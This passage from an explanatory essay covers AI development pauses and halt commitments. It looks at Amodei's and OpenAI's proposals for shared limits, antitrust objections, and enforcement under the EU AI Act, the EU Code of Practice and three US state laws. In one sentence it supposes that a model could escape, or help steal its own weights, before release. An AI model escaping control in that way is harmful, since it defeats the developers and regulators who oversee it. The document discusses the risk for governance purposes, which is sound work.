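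Amodei is less clear about how far he would go. He still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether fear of rivals is what keeps him from supporting a pause. If he would still oppose one, he must believe that safeguards can make continued development better than a joint halt, and thezvi finds no explanation for that belief.

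Anthropic also slowed down on its own. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

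Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race that close, especially since METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, so a short pause by one company may do less harm to it than companies fear. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, because share prices move for many reasons and Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks.

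Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. In the game, a developer would adopt mitigations that cost 3 if they earned it a reputation for safety worth 1.5, because the net cost would fall below 2. But Amodei admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that higher standards don't justify this acceleration if even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, and that a company could set an example from second place.

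### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

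The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The plan builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much better their monitoring must be before they cross each threshold. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind.

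To be fair between competitors, a shared threshold needs a shared measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. More capable models generally score lower.

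Perplexity scores can be compared fairly only if developers use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could then gain dangerous capabilities without crossing the limit, which is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

OpenAI and Amodei propose much the same rule. Companies would stop at a threshold and continue once their safeguards were sufficient, as in the older frameworks, but the rule would apply to every company.

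### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Competitors usually break the law when they agree to produce less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that agreements to slow AI development raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, because they can look like deals to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Miller reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver to let the laboratories discuss joint limits.

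An agreement between developers to halt training may break US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. US courts are generally more tolerant of common technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to test safeguards is therefore legally safer than an agreement to stop training, which gives developers a legal as well as a commercial reason to prefer joint mitigation to a joint halt.

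It is reasonable to suspect that a safety agreement between AI developers is a cartel, since companies in either one do better by holding back together. Unlike a cartel, which only harms customers, a safety agreement may also protect the public from a catastrophe. Regulators would have to judge how large that protection is, largely from evidence that the companies hold.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would mainly help established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Exempting small developers would partly answer the first complaint, and Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. But the exemption for small developers would have to end for any that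 built a dangerous model, or it would become the agreement's weak point.

A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid the antitrust problem and cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei prefers this route, but he also wants companies to set voluntary standards now because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

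### Those who have not agreed

Meta is the main American holdout. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory already has enough reason to move at a safe pace, which in effect means that mitigations are worth their cost to the company that pays for them. In the game, that is true up to a cost of 2. His argument works for ordinary safeguards, which help keep customers and avoid lawsuits, but not for more expensive ones that mostly protect other people. If Meta kept developing AI during a joint halt, it would also gain at the expense of every company that stopped.

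The US government has not supported a slowdown either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The White House accord Trump signed later that month is only voluntary. Without government support, the companies have no waiver, and no law binds those that refuse to slow down.

Chinese developers are the hardest to include. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to preserve the American lead. He supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic argues that democracies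 must lead in AI and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power.

American companies' lead over China limits how long they could slow down by themselves. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap.

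thezvi thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, because Chinese developers that caught up would not necessarily go on to push the frontier much further themselves. If they depend partly on copying American models, a slower frontier would slow them too. That is plausible, but it becomes less certain as they draw level.

Chip controls and cooperation with China may also work against each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Controls that doubled a lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would not make the race safer if they also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1.

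## Can law make a halt or a safeguard requirement binding?

A law could remove the main weakness of a voluntary promise, because a company can't rewrite a statute three weeks before a launch. But the American laws passed so far enforce whatever promise a company has published, and they let the company change it.

Lawmakers have three options. They can require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, while letting the company decide what the framework promises. They can forbid a company to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, whatever its own policy allows. Or they can give a regulator the power to stop a model even if the company objects. California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish and follow a framework. The European Union can order a model off the market, and most leading Western developers have signed an EU code in which they promise not to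 proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

### The halt commitment in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the risk, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

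These duties are broad, and companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should do as its models become more dangerous. For the main systemic risks, a company that signs the code defines measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It also leaves a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or attackers get around its safeguards.

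Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before proceeding. If necessary, it must also keep the model off the market or recall it.

This is a halt commitment, and it is broader than most signatories' own. OpenAI's framework halts training only at the Critical level, and Amazon's has no condition for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it is still a signatory. Its new policy lets it continue even if it considers the total risk from the industry unacceptable. That is compatible with the Code, which concerns the risks "stemming from the model". But if Anthropic found the risk from its own model unacceptable, the Code would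 require it to stop, even if its competitors continued.

The company still decides what "acceptable" means, and the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. A signatory might even try to argue that its own risk is acceptable because of its competitors' conduct. But before release, the company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a detailed justification for judging the risk acceptable and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

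### What Meta must show instead

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

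The AI Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code of practice. The Commission expects xAI, which signed only part of the code, to show "alternative adequate means" of complying with the parts of the Act that the other chapters cover. Meta is presumably in the same position for systemic risk, so it would have to persuade the Commission that its own framework, tests and safeguards meet the Act's requirements, without the legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

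Meta therefore has no obligation under Measure 4.2. But if it released a model whose risk it considered unacceptable, it would struggle to argue that it had mitigated a systemic risk.

### What the Commission can stop

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code.

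Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition), the Commission can request mitigations if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that doesn't comply with these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

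The Commission's powers under Article 93 of the EU AI Act are better suited to delaying a release than to halting development. The article mentions restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, but not stopping a training run. The Commission might request a mitigation that slows training, but a company could dispute whether that power extends to a full halt. This matters for models that could escape, or help someone steal their weights, before release.

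Article 93 also lets the Commission make a company's offer to carry out mitigations legally binding. The company can make such an offer in a "structured dialogue", which the Commission's AI Office can hold before requesting a measure. A promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards work might qualify, and the company could not then cancel it by editing its framework.

The Commission may not be able to use these powers quickly. Before it fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission also needs people who can judge a frontier model. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They thought the AI Office's staff were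 excellent but too few, with nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, from September 2025, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A company that commits in its framework to stop training at a threshold is therefore legally required to do so, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation if it carries on.

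The company can still change the clause without anyone's permission or advance notice. After a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, according to DLA Piper (2025). The law does not define "material". Deleting a halt clause would surely count, but a company that became more lenient about which safeguards were "sufficient" might not have modified its framework at all.

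New York nearly adopted a stricter design. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The developer itself would have determined whether a model created such a risk, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The ban covered deployment but not training, so a company could have continued training.

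The ban does not appear to have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with nearly the exact wording of California's law, and legislators won back only a few stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's law contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The addition of a new state office could still matter, because it can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

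Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company's framework must cover its capability thresholds and the mitigations it applies. The law resembles California's but adds a yearly independent audit of the company's compliance with the framework requirements. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

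| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Can a company weaken its own halt clause? | Yes | Apparently, since the Act follows California's text | Yes |
| Notice | New text and justification within 30 days | Apparently the same | New text and justification within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
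| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The penalties in the table apply when a company breaks the law, for example by ignoring its published framework. A company that weakens its halt clause and publishes the change on time faces no penalty.

Even for an outright breach, the fines are small compared with the cost of a halt. If each month of delay costs a company $30 million, a six-month halt would cost it $180 million, while a $1 million fine equals the cost of one day's delay. The total fine would be much larger if a court counted every day of forbidden training as a separate violation, but it is unclear what counts as one. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which might cost the company more than the fine.

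These laws may do more to expose a breach than to punish it. In Illinois, a company must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it (Cooley, 2026). An auditor could discover that a company had continued training when its own policy required a halt, which customers and journalists would struggle to detect. But the auditor could not fault the company for lawfully deleting its halt clause.

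Employees are another source of information, since the people working on a training run are the most likely to know that it should have stopped. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the three laws, but California lets certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting problems, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The three states' laws cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that is effectively every major developer in the world. But collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American assets would be harder.

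### The White House accord and federal law

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Under it, a board committee should receive assessors' reports, but a company that ignores them faces no fine, and a president's signature does not make such an agreement a statute.

The accord could gain some legal force through California's law. A company that wrote the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under that law would have to comply with them, but it could later remove them, just as it could remove a halt clause.

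Congress does not appear to have passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026. On 30 November, Amodei was still proposing one that would block models above certain thresholds. The Trump administration had already set up a voluntary regime for frontier models by executive order, according to Crowell & Moring. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that, under another order, the administration seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could remove some of the only binding American rules on safety frameworks.

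There does not appear to be a binding international agreement that would stop a dangerous model either. The Seoul commitments are only voluntary.

### A change one month before launch

Suppose a large American developer plans to launch a model in the EU and all three states on 1 March 2027. On 1 February, it replaces "stop development" with "develop with mitigations" in its framework, much as Meta did in 2026. The model has already crossed the threshold.

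| Rules | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois | Publish the new framework and a justification | 3 March |
| California and Illinois | Publish a transparency report on the model | Launch, 1 March |
| New York | Apparently the same two things | The same dates |
| EU Code, if it has signed | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, with a record of how and why it changed | 8 February |
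| EU Code, if it has signed | Determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Before any further development |
| EU Code, if it has signed | Send the AI Office a report justifying that conclusion | Before launch |
| EU AI Act, if it has not signed the Code | Show by other means that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk | Whenever the Commission asks |
| White House accord | Nothing that anyone can enforce | None |

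None of the American laws would stop the launch. The developer could publish its justification two days after the model came out. By launch day, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report, but readers might not yet know that it had dropped its promise to stop.

The old clause would still apply to what the developer did before 1 February. If tests had shown on 20 January that the model had crossed the threshold, and the developer had continued training, it would have broken its framework. Changing the text later presumably would not erase that violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to weaken its clause before the test results arrive. That would warn the public earlier, but it would also let the company drop its promise just before it applied.

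Changing the label would achieve much less in Europe. A signatory would still have to stop development if it found the risk unacceptable, because Measure 4.2 applies however the signatory's framework is worded. The Code also requires signatories to confirm their frameworks at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this deadline covers amendments as well as new frameworks, the developer could not make the change after 15 February.

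The Commission could then question the developer's conclusion, evaluate the model and request safeguards or a restriction on release. It might struggle to do all this in a month, but its powers continue after launch, so it could still request a withdrawal in April. Withdrawal would work for a hosted model, but if the weights had been published, copies would remain in circulation.

### Would companies write vaguer promises?

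If a company can be liable for breaking a clear halt clause but not for leaving it out, its lawyers have reason to prefer phrases like "may consider pausing". The timing of recent changes fits this objection. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and Meta dropped its "stop" label in April, soon after California's law took effect.

The evidence that the law caused either change is weak, though. Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic's change since February 2025, months before California passed its law, and he gave other reasons at length. Meta gave no reason. Google DeepMind had removed explicit references to a hold from its response plans by September 2025. The possible fine is also very small for companies of this size.

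Larger fines would make the objection more serious, because a fine big enough to make a company keep a costly promise is also big enough to discourage it from making one. Companies might also keep their firmest promises out of the documents they write to meet legal requirements. OpenAI already addresses legal requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its halt clause is in its Preparedness Framework. The first document builds on the second, so a court might enforce both, but a company could try to avoid that by making the two less connected.

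Supporters of enforcement can reply that a law should also specify the minimum content of a framework. The American laws specify little. California requires a company to describe, for example, how it secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use, and Illinois requires it to describe its thresholds and mitigations. Neither state specifies where a company must set a threshold or requires it to stop when it reaches one. A company could probably comply by writing that its experts will look for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and apply appropriate safeguards.

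The EU Code is much harder to satisfy with vague language. It requires measurable tiers, safeguards for each tier, a safety margin and a justification, in a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art". The Code uses that term to mean going "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR's 2025 model framework). A signatory that replaced a measurable tier with "significant risk, as judged by our experts" would have trouble defending the change.

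Minimum content rules can make a threshold clear, but they do less to determine how much risk a company may accept once a model has crossed it. A company could set precise tiers and still accept too much risk at each one. The Commission can challenge that judgement, but the American laws give no official the power to reject a company's safeguards as too weak. Lawmakers could set a maximum acceptable risk themselves or require an independent reviewer to approve the safeguards before work continues.
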